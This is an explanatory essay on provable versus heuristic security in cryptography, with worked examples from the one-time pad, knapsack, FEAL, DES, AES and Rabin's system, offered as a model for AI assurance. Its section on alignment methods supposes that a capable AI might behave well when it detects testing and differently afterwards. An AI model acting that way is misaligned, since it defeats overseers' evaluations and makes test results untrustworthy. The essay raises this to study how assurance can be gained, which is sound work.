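# Provable and heuristic security in cryptography as a model for AI assurance

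## What a claim of security says

Cryptography is the study of methods for protecting information against people who want to read it, alter it or forge it. An engineer designing a bridge can measure the load and add a safety margin, because the load does not change in response to the design. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) write in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that cryptography, by contrast, has to deal with "malicious human opponents who are clever, devious, and powerful". Such an opponent studies the design, looks for a case that nobody tested, and exploits it. This raises the question of what should count as good evidence that a system will withstand an intelligent attacker.

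Cryptographers have worked for well over a century on how to tell whether a design is secure, and they have two main answers. They trust some designs because skilled people have attacked them for years and failed. They trust others because someone has proved that breaking the design would also solve a mathematical problem that most experts believe is hard. Developers, regulators and users of artificial intelligence now face the same question. They want assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety or security.

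### Ciphers, keys and what the attacker knows

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, and back. A key is the secret value that controls the conversion. In Julius Caesar's cipher, the first example in Linux Magazine's *Airtight!*, the sender moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. That number is the key. With a key of 3, "Veni, vidi, vici" becomes "Yhql, ylgl, ylfl".

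Caesar and his correspondent had to share the key before they could write to each other in cipher. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, removes that need. The receiver makes a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Digital signatures also use a pair of keys, to authenticate documents. The holder of the private key computes a short string from a document, and anyone can check that string with the public key, but only the holder should be able to produce it. A hash function, which needs no key, condenses an input of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find two inputs that have the same output. Signers usually sign the hash of a document instead of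 the document itself, so an attacker who found two such inputs could move a signature from one document to the other.

Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the whole design and lacks only the secret key. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set out principles for military ciphers in 1883. Real codebreakers often do not know which system they face, but Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gives two reasons for assuming that they do. First, uncertainty about the system can be treated as part of the key. An attacker who suspects any of three ciphers faces, in effect, one larger cipher whose key begins with a choice among three, which adds very little work. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because designs leak. Publishing a design also lets strangers look for its flaws and report them.

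### Bits of security

Designers state the strength of a scheme in bits. A scheme has *k* bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2ᵏ operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the strength of the algorithms it recommends in almost the same way. If nobody knows a better attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key than trying the keys one at a time, an attacker has 2¹²⁸ keys to search, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tests a trillion keys a second would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years, on average, to find the right one, and a billion such machines together would still need about five billion years. One of those machines would find a 56-bit key, the length in the US encryption standard of 1977, in about ten hours on average.

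The length of a key sets only an upper limit on a cipher's security. Simple substitution, the cipher used in newspaper puzzles, replaces each letter according to a scrambled alphabet, which is the key. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, which corresponds to 88 bits. Shannon imagined a device that tried one key every microsecond. It would need about 6 × 10¹² years on average, twice the figure he printed, because he took 26! to be 2 × 10²⁶. Yet people solve these ciphers by hand, without trying whole keys, so the security is far below 88 bits. Some letters are more common in English than others, and Shannon calculated that counting the letters in a 200-letter ciphertext cuts the possible keys to about 2 × 10¹⁴. The solver can then test a guess about one letter without knowing the others.

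Because the definition refers to the best known attack, the number of bits falls when someone publishes a faster one, although nothing in the cipher has changed. The word "operation" is also imprecise, since different machines do different things in one step. For newer schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, NIST therefore sets its levels by comparison with a reference task. Breaking the scheme must take at least about as much computation as that task, such as searching all the keys of a standard cipher with a 256-bit key.

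### The one-time pad

The one-time pad, which descends from a system Gilbert Vernam devised in 1917, keeps a message secret however ingenious the attacker is. The sender writes the message as a string of *n* bits, makes a key of *n* bits by tossing a fair coin *n* times, and flips each message bit where the key has a 1. The receiver, who has a copy of the key, flips the same bits back, and both sides then destroy the key.

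Shannon defined perfect secrecy as the condition that the attacker's probability for each possible message is exactly the same after seeing the ciphertext as before. The pad meets this condition, and the argument is short. Suppose the attacker intercepts a ciphertext *c*. For any *n*-bit message *m*, exactly one key turns *m* into *c*, namely the key with a 1 wherever *m* and *c* differ. The coin tosses make every key equally likely, with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so

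P(*c* | *m*) = 2⁻ⁿ for every message *m*.

Whatever the message was, *c* had the same chance of appearing, so P(*c*) is 2⁻ⁿ too. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*) × P(*c* | *m*) / P(*c*) = P(*m*).

Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and a key chosen by one coin toss. On heads, the sender encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and on tails the reverse. Suppose an attacker thinks "yes" is 70% likely and then intercepts a 0. Either message had a one-half chance of producing a 0, so the attacker's estimate stays at 70%. More computing power does not help. With a longer pad, trying every key produces every possible message of that length exactly once.

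This proof is unconditional in the sense that it sets no limit on the attacker's computing power and does not assume that any problem is hard to solve. It does assume that each key is used only once. If two messages are encrypted with the same key, an attacker can combine the ciphertexts to cancel out the key, leaving the differences between the messages, which are often enough to read both. Shannon's theorem also covers only secrecy, so it does not rule out an attacker changing a message without reading it. For example, if a bank sends payment orders under a one-time pad and the first twenty bits hold the amount in dollars, an attacker who intercepts an order can flip the first bit of the ciphertext. When the receiver decrypts it, the first bit of the amount is flipped too, and an order for $100 becomes an order for $524,388.

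The pad's other drawback is the length of its key, and Shannon showed that perfect secrecy requires a key this long. For any ciphertext *c* that might occur, each message must have some key that encrypts it to *c*, since otherwise an attacker who saw *c* could rule that message out. One key cannot encrypt two different messages to *c*, because the receiver would not know which one to read. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages, and a cipher that can carry any *n*-bit message needs a key of at least *n* bits. A hospital that wanted to back up a terabyte of records this way would first have to get a terabyte of random key to the other site by some route that was already secure. Shannon thought the pad suitable for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where only a few messages are possible. Spies also found it practical. The Soviet agent Rudolf Abel had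 a one-time key in a booklet about the size of a postage stamp when US agents arrested him in 1957.

### Two ways to support a practical cipher

Almost everyone else uses ciphers that protect long messages, and many of them, under one short key, which rules out perfect secrecy. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of ciphertext are usually enough to leave only one sensible English solution to a simple substitution. Most ciphers with short keys have a threshold of this kind, past which the ciphertext determines the message and only the work of finding it protects the sender. The claim of security is then that the attacker cannot learn anything with feasible effort. This is weaker than the claim that the attacker cannot learn anything at all, and it needs its own justification.

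Shannon described two ways to design a cipher that is hard to break by any method. The designer can try to describe the attacker's possible methods in terms general enough to cover all of them, then build the cipher to resist them. Or the designer can build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious, such as a large system of complicated equations. Shannon wrote that resisting familiar attacks was not enough, because many ciphers "designed to resist all the known methods of solution" had later been broken by new ones.

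Nobody has found a description that covers every possible method, so in practice the first route relies on track record. Designers follow principles that block the known attacks, then publish the design. Other cryptographers try to break it, a practice called cryptanalysis. If they succeed, the designers repair the cipher or drop it. If they keep failing, the design gains heuristic security, which is confidence based on design principles and failed attacks rather than on a proof about the whole design. How much confidence it gains depends heavily on who tried to break it and for how long, and a cipher that is unbroken only because nobody has studied it gains none. Testers can never say they have finished, so users have to decide for themselves when the record is long enough.

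In the 1980s the second route became a research programme called provable security. Its main tool is the reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to a problem believed to be hard. Communications of the ACM's *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?* sets out three steps. Researchers first write a security definition, which states precisely what the attacker can do and what counts as success. They then choose a hardness assumption, the unproved claim that a given problem cannot be solved with feasible effort. Finally, they construct a reduction that links the two. Unlike a track record of failed attacks, a correct reduction covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided they fall within the definition.

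A "provable" security claim is still conditional. The theorem has the form "if this problem is hard, then no feasible attack of this kind succeeds". It can be as certain as any other theorem in mathematics, but nobody has proved that problems such as factoring large numbers are hard. An unconditional proof that some cipher with short keys resists every feasible attack would also prove that P is not equal to NP, a major open problem in computer science, so the condition is likely to remain for a long time. People believe factoring is hard because mathematicians have looked for a fast method for a very long time without finding one, which is again evidence from failed attacks. A reduction makes the security of a new design, which few people have examined, depend on the hardness of an old problem that many have.

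The "then" covers only the scheme on paper and the definition of security used. ElGamal, a public-key encryption scheme, has a proof of security against attackers who see the public key and encrypt whatever they like. Communications of the ACM describes how researchers broke it as used in OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting email. The standard allowed several incompatible interpretations, and a side-channel attack, which exploits physical traces of a computation such as its running time, could recover the private key. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who have criticised the field since *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), would prefer the word "argument" to "proof" because, they say, outsiders who hear "proof" stop asking questions. The word "proof" has stuck, but they accurately describe its meaning as "conditional and contingent".

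### Alignment methods and the demand for proof

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system act as its developers intend. A common one is to have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce answers they rate highly. Most of the evidence that such methods work is of the first kind above, in which developers and outside testers try to provoke bad behaviour and report how often they succeed. Some people want more than this, for reasons a cryptographer would recognise. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a system will meet, and some users will search deliberately for inputs the testers missed. A very capable system might also behave well when it can tell it is being tested and differently afterwards. The system would then itself be the opponent, and good test results would be weak evidence. A proof that covered every input would address these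 worries, if someone could state precisely what "as its developers intend" means and find assumptions worth relying on.

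## How ciphers without proofs are built, broken and trusted

A cipher based on a problem that mathematicians believe is hard can still lack a proof of security, because an attacker may be able to read the messages without solving that problem. Attackers did this to the knapsack system, one of the first public-key encryption schemes, which Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published in 1978.

### The knapsack system

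The knapsack problem is to find which of a list of whole numbers, called weights, add up to a given target. With 100 weights there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, and the best general method known to Odlyzko when he wrote *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* takes about 2⁵⁰ steps. The problem is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every knapsack would give fast methods for a large class of other problems, for which decades of work have found none.

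Some knapsacks are easy, however. If each weight is larger than all the earlier ones put together, as in the list 2, 3, 7, 14, anyone can solve the problem by starting with the largest weight and working down. Merkle and Hellman started with an easy list and disguised it. The receiver keeps 2, 3, 7, 14 private and chooses a modulus larger than their sum, say 31, and a multiplier, say 17. She multiplies each weight by 17 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 31. The weight 2 becomes 34, which leaves 3, and the whole list becomes 3, 20, 26, 21, which she publishes as her public key.

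To send the bits 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public weights and transmits the total, 3 + 26 + 21 = 50. The receiver undoes her multiplication by 17 by multiplying by 11, because 17 × 11 = 187 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31. She computes 50 × 11 = 550, which leaves a remainder of 23. This is now an easy knapsack, which she solves by trying her private weights from largest to smallest. The weight 14 fits into 23 and leaves 9, and 7 fits into 9 and leaves 2. The weight 3 does not fit, and the weight 2 fits exactly. She used the first, third and fourth weights, so the message is 1011.

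Odlyzko estimated that with about 100 weights the scheme could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, the public-key scheme based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An eavesdropper who sees only the public list and the number 50 seems to face a general knapsack problem. In the spring of 1982, Adi Shamir announced a fast attack that avoids that problem.

Shamir's attack uses a trace that the disguise leaves behind. Multiplying any public weight *a* by 11 and subtracting some multiple *k* of 31 gives back a private weight *b*:

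11*a* − 31*k* = *b*, and therefore 11/31 − *k*/*a* = *b*/(31*a*).

The right-hand side is small because the private weights are small, so for every public weight *a*, the secret fraction 11/31 lies just above some fraction *k*/*a*. In the example these fractions are 1/3, 7/20, 9/26 and 7/21. In a full-sized key with *n* weights, the smallest private weights have about *n* bits and the public weights that hide them about 2*n*, so the fractions for those weights are far closer to the secret one. Five numbers of that size almost never match this closely by chance, and usually only one set of values for *k* fits. Shamir found those values with Hendrik Lenstra's method for solving inequalities in whole numbers, which is fast when the number of unknowns is fixed. The attacker does not know which five public weights hide the smallest private ones, but can try every choice.

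The attacker can read the message without recovering the receiver's own numbers. In the example, any fraction strictly between 6/17 and 5/14 removes the disguise. With 16/45, the attacker multiplies the public weights by 16 and keeps the remainders after division by 45, which gives another easy list: 3, 5, 11, 21. The same step turns the ciphertext 50 into 35, which is 3 + 11 + 21, so the attacker reads 1011, as the receiver does.

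NP-completeness gave no protection because it concerns the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast method solves every knapsack, but most knapsacks could still be easy, and so could the ones a key generator produces. Every Merkle-Hellman key is an easy knapsack in disguise. Lagarias later proved that a variant of Shamir's attack breaks all but a small fraction of the basic keys, and that the fraction that resists shrinks as the number of weights grows. Ernest Brickell broke a version that repeated the disguise several times. Other methods solve many knapsacks with very large weights, even when the weights have no hidden structure.

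Shamir had earlier argued for the system's strength in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)*, which showed that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden trapdoor is as hard as solving general knapsacks. But nobody had shown that it is hard to read messages encrypted with the keys people actually generate, which a useful guarantee would have required.

### FEAL and the cost of each repair

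Much of the world's encrypted data relies on block ciphers, in which both parties share one secret key. A block cipher scrambles a fixed-size block of data, often 64 or 128 bits, by repeating a simple step called a round. Each round mixes in a subkey derived from the main key. One round is usually easy to undo, so designers use many rounds, though each extra one makes the cipher slower.

In 1987 Akihiro Shimizu and Shoji Miyaguchi, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, published FEAL, a four-round block cipher designed to run fast on cheap 8-bit processors. In 1988 Bert den Boer recovered its key with 100 to 10,000 chosen plaintexts, which are messages the attacker picks and gets the target to encrypt. By 1990 another attack needed at most 20.

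NTT responded to den Boer's attack by doubling the rounds to eight. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of Feal and N-Hash*, Biham and Shamir (1991) also broke that version, with about 2,000 chosen plaintexts and less than two minutes on a personal computer. NTT then let users choose the number of rounds and offered a variant with a 128-bit key instead of a 64-bit one. Biham and Shamir showed that their attack was still faster than trying every 64-bit key for any version with up to 31 rounds. The longer key did not make the attack harder, because the attack finds the subkeys directly and does not depend on how the cipher derives them.

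An attack that is faster than key search in theory can still be impossible in practice. Biham and Shamir's attack on 31-round FEAL needed 2⁶³ chosen plaintexts, half of all possible 64-bit blocks. But attacks on versions with fewer rounds kept improving. *Self evaluation of FEAL-NX*, a defence of the 128-bit variant, lists a 1995 attack that needs about a dozen chosen plaintexts against eight rounds. Biham and Carmeli (2013) recovered the key of an eight-round FEAL from 2¹⁴ known plaintexts, about 16,000, for a prize that the cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui had announced in 2012. Known plaintexts are messages that the attacker has learned but did not choose, so they are usually easier to get than chosen ones.

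*Self evaluation of FEAL-NX* argues that FEAL with at least 32 rounds resists the main published attacks, and that may be right. But 32 is eight times the original number, and the extra rounds slow down a cipher whose main attraction was speed.

### Differential cryptanalysis, step by step

Biham and Shamir's attack on FEAL used differential cryptanalysis, a method they had developed against the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 1977 US standard with the 56-bit key. IBM designed DES around 1974 to encrypt 64-bit blocks in 16 rounds. In each round, half of the block passes through eight S-boxes, fixed lookup tables that take six bits and return four. Before each lookup, the cipher combines the six message bits with six key bits.

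Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages through a cipher, where the difference is a string with a 1 wherever the two disagree. A cryptanalyst who follows a single message through 16 rounds soon gets stuck, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. Mixing in a subkey flips the same bits in both messages, so their difference stays the same whatever the key is.

The S-boxes do change the difference, but unevenly. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example from the first S-box. Of the 32 pairs of inputs whose difference is 110100, eight produce outputs with the difference 0010. An attacker who knows the input difference can therefore predict the output difference correctly a quarter of the time. If all 16 output differences were equally likely, the chance would be one in sixteen.

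The attacker links such predictions from round to round into a differential trail, which specifies the difference expected after each round. The trail's probability is, to a good approximation, the product of the probabilities at its active S-boxes, those where the two messages differ. The attacker then requests encryptions of many message pairs that have the trail's starting difference. A few of these, called right pairs, follow the whole trail.

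A right pair reveals key bits in the last round. *Differential Cryptanalysis* (Biham, 2014) lists the inputs to the first S-box that differ only in the last bit and give outputs that differ in all four bits. There are only two such pairs, 30 with 31 and 42 with 43. Suppose the ciphertexts show that the six-bit values going into this S-box, before the cipher mixed in the key, were 35 for one message and 34 for the other. The six key bits must turn 35 into 30, 31, 42 or 43, so they must be 61, 60, 9 or 8, which leaves four candidates out of 64.

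The attacker cannot be certain which pairs are right, so he counts how often the pairs suggest each key value. A right pair always includes the true key bits among the values it suggests, while wrong pairs suggest random values. Against eight-round FEAL, Biham and Shamir used a trail with probability 1/128, so 1,000 pairs contained about eight right ones, enough for the true value to stand out.

### What happened to DES

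For more than 15 years, no published attack on full DES was faster than trying keys one by one. Cryptanalysts attacked versions with fewer rounds and worked upwards. David Chaum and Jan-Hendrik Evertse reached six rounds, an attack by Donald Davies reached eight, and Biham and Shamir's first differential attack reached 15. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (1993) then broke all 16 with 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts and computation equivalent to about 2³⁷ encryptions, compared with 2⁵⁵ for key search. The table gives the number of chosen plaintexts their attacks needed for the two ciphers.

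| Rounds | FEAL | DES |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 2,000 | 2¹⁴, about 16,000 |
| 16 | 2²⁹, about 540 million | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion |
| 24 | 2⁴⁵, about 35 trillion | (DES has only 16 rounds) |

FEAL with 24 rounds was weaker against differential cryptanalysis than DES with 16. IBM's designers had known about the attack by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. One of them, Coppersmith, published their criteria 20 years later. Under one rule, for any nonzero input difference, no output difference may occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each active S-box contributes a probability of at most 1/4. Other rules force differences to spread, so any trail averages at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round. Over 16 rounds, that makes about 26 active S-boxes and a probability of at most about 2⁻⁵¹.

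IBM kept all this secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency, since publishing the criteria would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers. Some outsiders suspected that the secrecy hid a deliberate weakness. Because the method stayed secret, NTT's designers published FEAL in 1987 with no defence against it, 13 years after IBM knew of it.

The designers of DES seem not to have anticipated linear cryptanalysis, which Matsui published in the early 1990s. The attack uses equations that combine some bits of the plaintext, ciphertext and key, and that hold slightly more or less than half the time. With enough known plaintexts, an attacker can use this small bias to find key bits. IBM had required that no single output bit of an S-box be close to a linear function of the input bits, but this did not prevent Matsui's attack. Matsui (1994), in *The First Experimental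 Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, reported recovering a full DES key with 2⁴³ known plaintexts and twelve computers in fifty days, forty of which were spent generating the data. A real attacker would have to collect about 70 terabytes of traffic encrypted under one key, along with the matching plaintext.

In practice it was easier to try every key. Critics had said since the 1970s that DES's 56-bit keys were too short, and in 1997 the company RSA set a public challenge to find one. The first search took 96 days and the second, in February 1998, took 41 (Electronic Frontier Foundation [EFF], 1999). In July 1998 EFF, a US civil-liberties group, found a key in 56 hours with its own machine, which cost less than $250,000, and won $10,000. The machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and had covered about a quarter of the possible keys when it found the right one.

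Cryptanalysts never found a practical shortcut through the 16 rounds of DES that was cheaper than building a machine of this kind. The cipher's structure held up well through twenty years of attack, but its key was too short, as critics had said from the start.

### How NIST chose AES

NIST asked for a replacement in September 1997. In 1998 it accepted 15 designs and asked cryptographers everywhere to analyse them (NIST 2001). The competing teams had a particular reason to find faults in each other's designs. Susan Landau reports that rivals found a weakness in Magenta, the German telephone company's design, during the first public meeting. Nearly 200 cryptographers discussed the candidates again in Rome in March 1999 (Dworkin 1999). NIST then named five finalists.

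After another round of public analysis, nobody had a working attack on any of the five finalists, and NIST judged all of them adequately secure. It weighed their overall merits, including speed and ease of implementation, and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in late 2001.

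AES arranges a 128-bit block as a four-by-four grid of bytes. A round replaces every byte using the same S-box, shifts the rows so that the four bytes of each column end up in different columns, mixes the bytes within each column, and adds a subkey. AES uses ten rounds with a 128-bit key, twelve with a 192-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key.

This regular structure permits a partial proof of security against differential attacks, based mainly on two facts. First, any given change in the input to the AES S-box produces any particular output change with probability at most 2⁻⁶. Second, if two blocks differ in a column before the mixing step, the number of differing bytes in that column before mixing plus the number after is at least five.

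The second fact gives at least five active S-boxes over two rounds, since each differing byte passes through an S-box. Over four rounds, the same fact applies again to any column where the two blocks differ at the mixing step between the second and third rounds. At least five differing bytes enter or leave that column. Because of the row shift, those that enter come from different columns of the second round, and those that leave go to different columns of the fourth. The second and fourth rounds together therefore contain at least five columns with differences. Each of these columns accounts for at least five active S-boxes, counting the bytes on both sides of the mixing step that produced it, so the total is at least 5 × 5 = 25.

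A four-round trail therefore has probability at most (2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The 2¹²⁸ possible blocks form only 2¹²⁷ pairs with any given difference, so even an attacker with every possible plaintext should expect no pair to follow the trail. DES has no bound this strong, even over all 16 rounds.

The bound applies only to individual trails, but many trails can lead from the same starting difference to the same final one, and their probabilities add up. It also depends on treating the S-boxes as statistically independent, which is not exactly true. Most importantly, it covers only differential cryptanalysis. Daemen and Rijmen gave a similar bound for linear cryptanalysis, but bounds on known attacks do not limit new ones. Matsui designed the cipher MISTY1 in 1995 with proofs of resistance to both differential and linear attacks, but in 2015 Yosuke Todo broke it in theory using another method, integral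 cryptanalysis.

### The attack record of AES

The best known attack on the full cipher in ordinary use dates from 2011. It finds a 128-bit key with about 2¹²⁶ operations instead of 2¹²⁸, roughly four times fewer, and needs 2⁸⁸ blocks of data encrypted under that key. It reduces the work by a factor of about five for 192-bit keys and three for 256-bit keys, but none of these reductions is large enough to help a real attacker.

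A larger theoretical break of AES-256, from 2009, takes about 2¹⁰⁰ operations. The attacker must see data encrypted under several keys that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. Well-designed systems pick keys at random, so the attack does not apply to them, but an engineer using AES-256 in an unusual design would need to know about it.

Attacks on shortened versions of a cipher are a better measure of how close cryptanalysts are to breaking it. When Daemen and Rijmen designed Rijndael, they knew of attacks on six rounds of the version with a 128-bit key, and they added four more rounds as a safety margin. By 2000 other cryptographers had reached seven rounds, which reduced the margin to three. Published single-key attacks, including one that an AI system found in July 2026, have not gone beyond seven rounds since, but they now need fewer resources. A 2013 attack on seven rounds needs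 slightly under 2¹⁰⁰ chosen plaintexts and similar amounts of time and memory.

### When a track record deserves trust

These histories suggest that failed attacks count as evidence only if the design stays fixed. Each time NTT changed FEAL, some of the earlier analysis no longer applied, and users had to wait for new attacks before they knew much about the new version. The 16 rounds of DES never changed, so results from 1985 and 1993 applied to the same cipher.

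The design also has to be public, and attackers need a reason to work on it. Prizes and academic reputation both motivated attacks on DES and FEAL. In the AES competition, each team could improve its chances by breaking another's entry. Even so, the public record covers only what people publish, and for years it left out IBM's knowledge of differential attacks.

Ciphers need years of public study because new methods of attack arrive slowly. Linear cryptanalysis came 18 years after DES was proposed as a standard. A cipher that has been public for two years has mostly faced methods its designers already knew. Designers can only prepare for later methods by leaving a safety margin, which they do by adding extra rounds. The extra rounds also give users warning. As attacks advance from six rounds to seven, or from eight to fifteen, users can see the margin shrinking and plan a replacement before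 the full cipher is broken. The Merkle-Hellman system had no comparable measure of partial progress, and it went from unbroken to broken in a single announcement.

AES and DES alone are not enough to judge this way of building ciphers. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir wrote that the ciphers which followed DES rested on "ad-hoc heuristic arguments, with no theoretical justification". They applied their one method to FEAL, Khafre, REDOC-II, LOKI, Lucifer and others, most of them now forgotten. Knapsack schemes did no better, and Odlyzko counted only a few that nobody had yet broken. The years of failed attacks on AES are good evidence that it is secure, because they came after NIST had chosen it and could have succeeded. We can infer very little from them about a new cipher whose designers make the same kind of argument. Its chances of staying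 unbroken seem closer to those of all the designs that started out unbroken, including the ones that no longer appear in textbooks.

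## How a security proof by reduction works

To build a reduction, a cryptographer assumes that some attacker breaks the scheme in time *t* with probability ε, but assumes nothing about how the attack works. She then describes a second procedure, the solver, which runs the attacker as a subroutine and solves the hard problem in time *t′* with probability ε′. She calculates *t′* and ε′ from *t* and ε. If nobody can solve the problem in time *t′* with probability ε′, then nobody can break the scheme in time *t* with probability ε.

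The solver normally cannot look inside the attacker. Paillier and Villar's *Trading One-Wayness against Chosen-Ciphertext Security in Factoring-Based Encryption* defines "black-box" reductions, in which the solver only supplies inputs and reads the answers. This makes the solver harder to design. The attacker may succeed only against real keys and ciphertexts, so the solver must produce inputs that look exactly like them without knowing the secret key. It must also choose the inputs so that the attacker's answer helps solve the hard problem.

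### The parts of a security proof

The introduction described a definition, an assumption and a reduction. Koblitz and Menezes add a step before these and a step after them, which gives five parts:

- The protocol description covers every step, including how the parties choose their keys and what they check before they accept a message.
- The definition states the attacker's goal, the ways the attacker can interact with honest users, and the computing power available.
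- The assumptions state what the proof takes for granted, for example that factoring is hard.
- The proof shows that if the attacker succeeds, at least one of the assumptions is false.
- The interpretation tells the people who will use the scheme what the theorem guarantees, and nothing beyond that.

Each part can fail while the others are sound. Koblitz and Menezes give an example of a faulty description in an international standard for anonymous signing by a computer's security chip. The standard left out a check that rejects a degenerate credential, one made of the mathematical equivalent of the number 1, so anybody could produce valid signatures on a chip's behalf. A gap like this easily carries over into the proof, because someone who reads "Bob sends a credential" in the description tends to assume in the proof that Bob really sent one.

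### Rabin's system with small numbers

In *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, Rabin (1979) proved a result that he believed was the first of its kind. The receiver chooses two large primes, keeps them private and publishes their product *N*. A sender encrypts a message, written as a number *x* below *N*, by squaring *x* and keeping the remainder after division by *N*. (Rabin's own formula was *x*(*x* + *b*) for a published constant *b*, but completing the square turns this into squaring.) The attacker sees *N* and a ciphertext, and wins by finding a number whose square leaves the same remainder. The assumption is that factoring *N* is hard.

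With the primes 7 and 11, *N* = 77. If the ciphertext is 23, the receiver works with each prime separately. Dividing 23 by 7 leaves 2, and among the numbers below 7, only 3 and 4 have squares that also leave 2. Dividing 23 by 11 leaves 1, and among the numbers below 11, only 1 and 10 have squares that also leave 1. Each number in the first pair combines with each in the second to give one number below 77, so 23 has four square roots modulo 77: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The receiver needs a convention for identifying the message among them, such as a fixed pattern at the end of every message. Someone who does not know the primes cannot split the problem up this way.

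Now suppose that an attacker can find square roots modulo 77 by some unknown method. To factor 77, the solver picks a random number, say *r* = 10, squares it to get 100, subtracts 77 and gives the attacker the remainder, 23. The attacker returns 45. The solver subtracts its own root from the attacker's, which gives 35, and computes the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77. Euclid's method does this quickly even for numbers hundreds of digits long. Here 77 − 2 × 35 = 7, and 7 divides 35, so the greatest common divisor is 7 and the solver has factored 77 into 7 × 11.

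This works because 45² and 10² leave the same remainder when divided by 77, so 77 divides 45² − 10² = (45 − 10) × (45 + 10) = 35 × 55. But 77 divides neither 35 nor 55, so one of its two primes must divide 35 and the other must divide 55. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is therefore the prime that divides 35. The table gives the outcome for each root the attacker might have returned.

| Root returned | Remainder mod 7 | Remainder mod 11 | Root minus 10 | Greatest common divisor with 77 |
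|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 77 (no use) |
| 32 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| 45 | 3 | 1 | 35 | 7 |
| 67 | 4 | 1 | 57 | 1 (no use) |

Two of the four roots give a factor, and the attacker cannot deliberately avoid them, because it sees only 23 and the solver was equally likely to have started from 10, 32, 45 or 67. For example, if the attacker always answers 23 with 45, the solver factors 77 when it started from 10 or 67 and learns nothing when it started from 32 or 45. The solver's chance of success is one half whatever rule the attacker uses. If the solver fails, it picks a new *r* and tries again.

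The solver therefore needs two correct answers on average. By Rabin's first theorem, if the attacker takes *F* steps to find a root, the solver factors *N* in about 2*F* + 2 log₂ *N* steps. The last term is the number of steps needed to compute the greatest common divisor. For a 2,048-bit *N*, it is about 4,096, which is negligible.

His second theorem covers an attacker who only sometimes succeeds. If the attacker's method decrypts one ciphertext in a thousand, the solver needs to run it about 2,000 times on average. So if factoring a particular *N* takes at least 2¹¹² steps, such a method must take at least about 2¹⁰¹ steps under that key, because 2,000 is about 2¹¹. The guarantee is a little weaker than the assumption, as it usually is in a reduction.

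Rabin also proposed the function for signatures, where the signer takes a square root and anyone can check it by squaring. He pointed out that a forger whose method worked on only 1% of messages could have a computer search that 1% for useful ones, such as payment instructions, so even rare successes mattered commercially. Rabin's theorem applies to each *N* separately and to almost every message under it. Neither the Merkle-Hellman knapsack system nor RSA had a comparable theorem. Anyone who can factor the RSA modulus can decrypt, but there might be a way to decrypt without factoring.

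The theorem covers only the recovery of a whole message that the sender in effect chose at random. If the message is either "yes" or "no" in a known format, an eavesdropper can square both possibilities and see which one matches the ciphertext. This attack requires no factoring and does not contradict the theorem.

### The same calculation as an attack

Suppose the receiver will decrypt ciphertexts for strangers. A mail program, for example, might quote the decrypted text when it replies to a garbled message. An attacker picks 10, squares it modulo 77 to get 23, sends 23 and reads 45 in the reply. The attacker then computes the greatest common divisor of 77 and 35, the difference between 45 and 10. The result is 7, so the primes are 7 and 11, and the attacker can read everything sent to that receiver from then on. After ten attempts with different starting numbers, the chance of not having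 found a factor is 1 in 1,024.

This is the solver's procedure from the proof, with the real receiver in place of the imaginary attacker. The proof shows that anything that takes square roots modulo *N* can be used to factor *N*, and the receiver takes square roots modulo *N*. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, soon pointed this out, according to MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. The theorem remains true because it assumes an attacker who has only the public key and a ciphertext and cannot get anything decrypted. It therefore doesn't cover a user who lets attackers choose ciphertexts for decryption.

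Signatures have the same weakness, and it matters more there because some people sign whatever others give them. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) gives the example of a notary public. Rabin had already guarded against this by having the signer add a random suffix (of 60 bits, for instance) to each message and hash the result before taking a square root, so an outsider cannot choose the number whose root the signer reveals.

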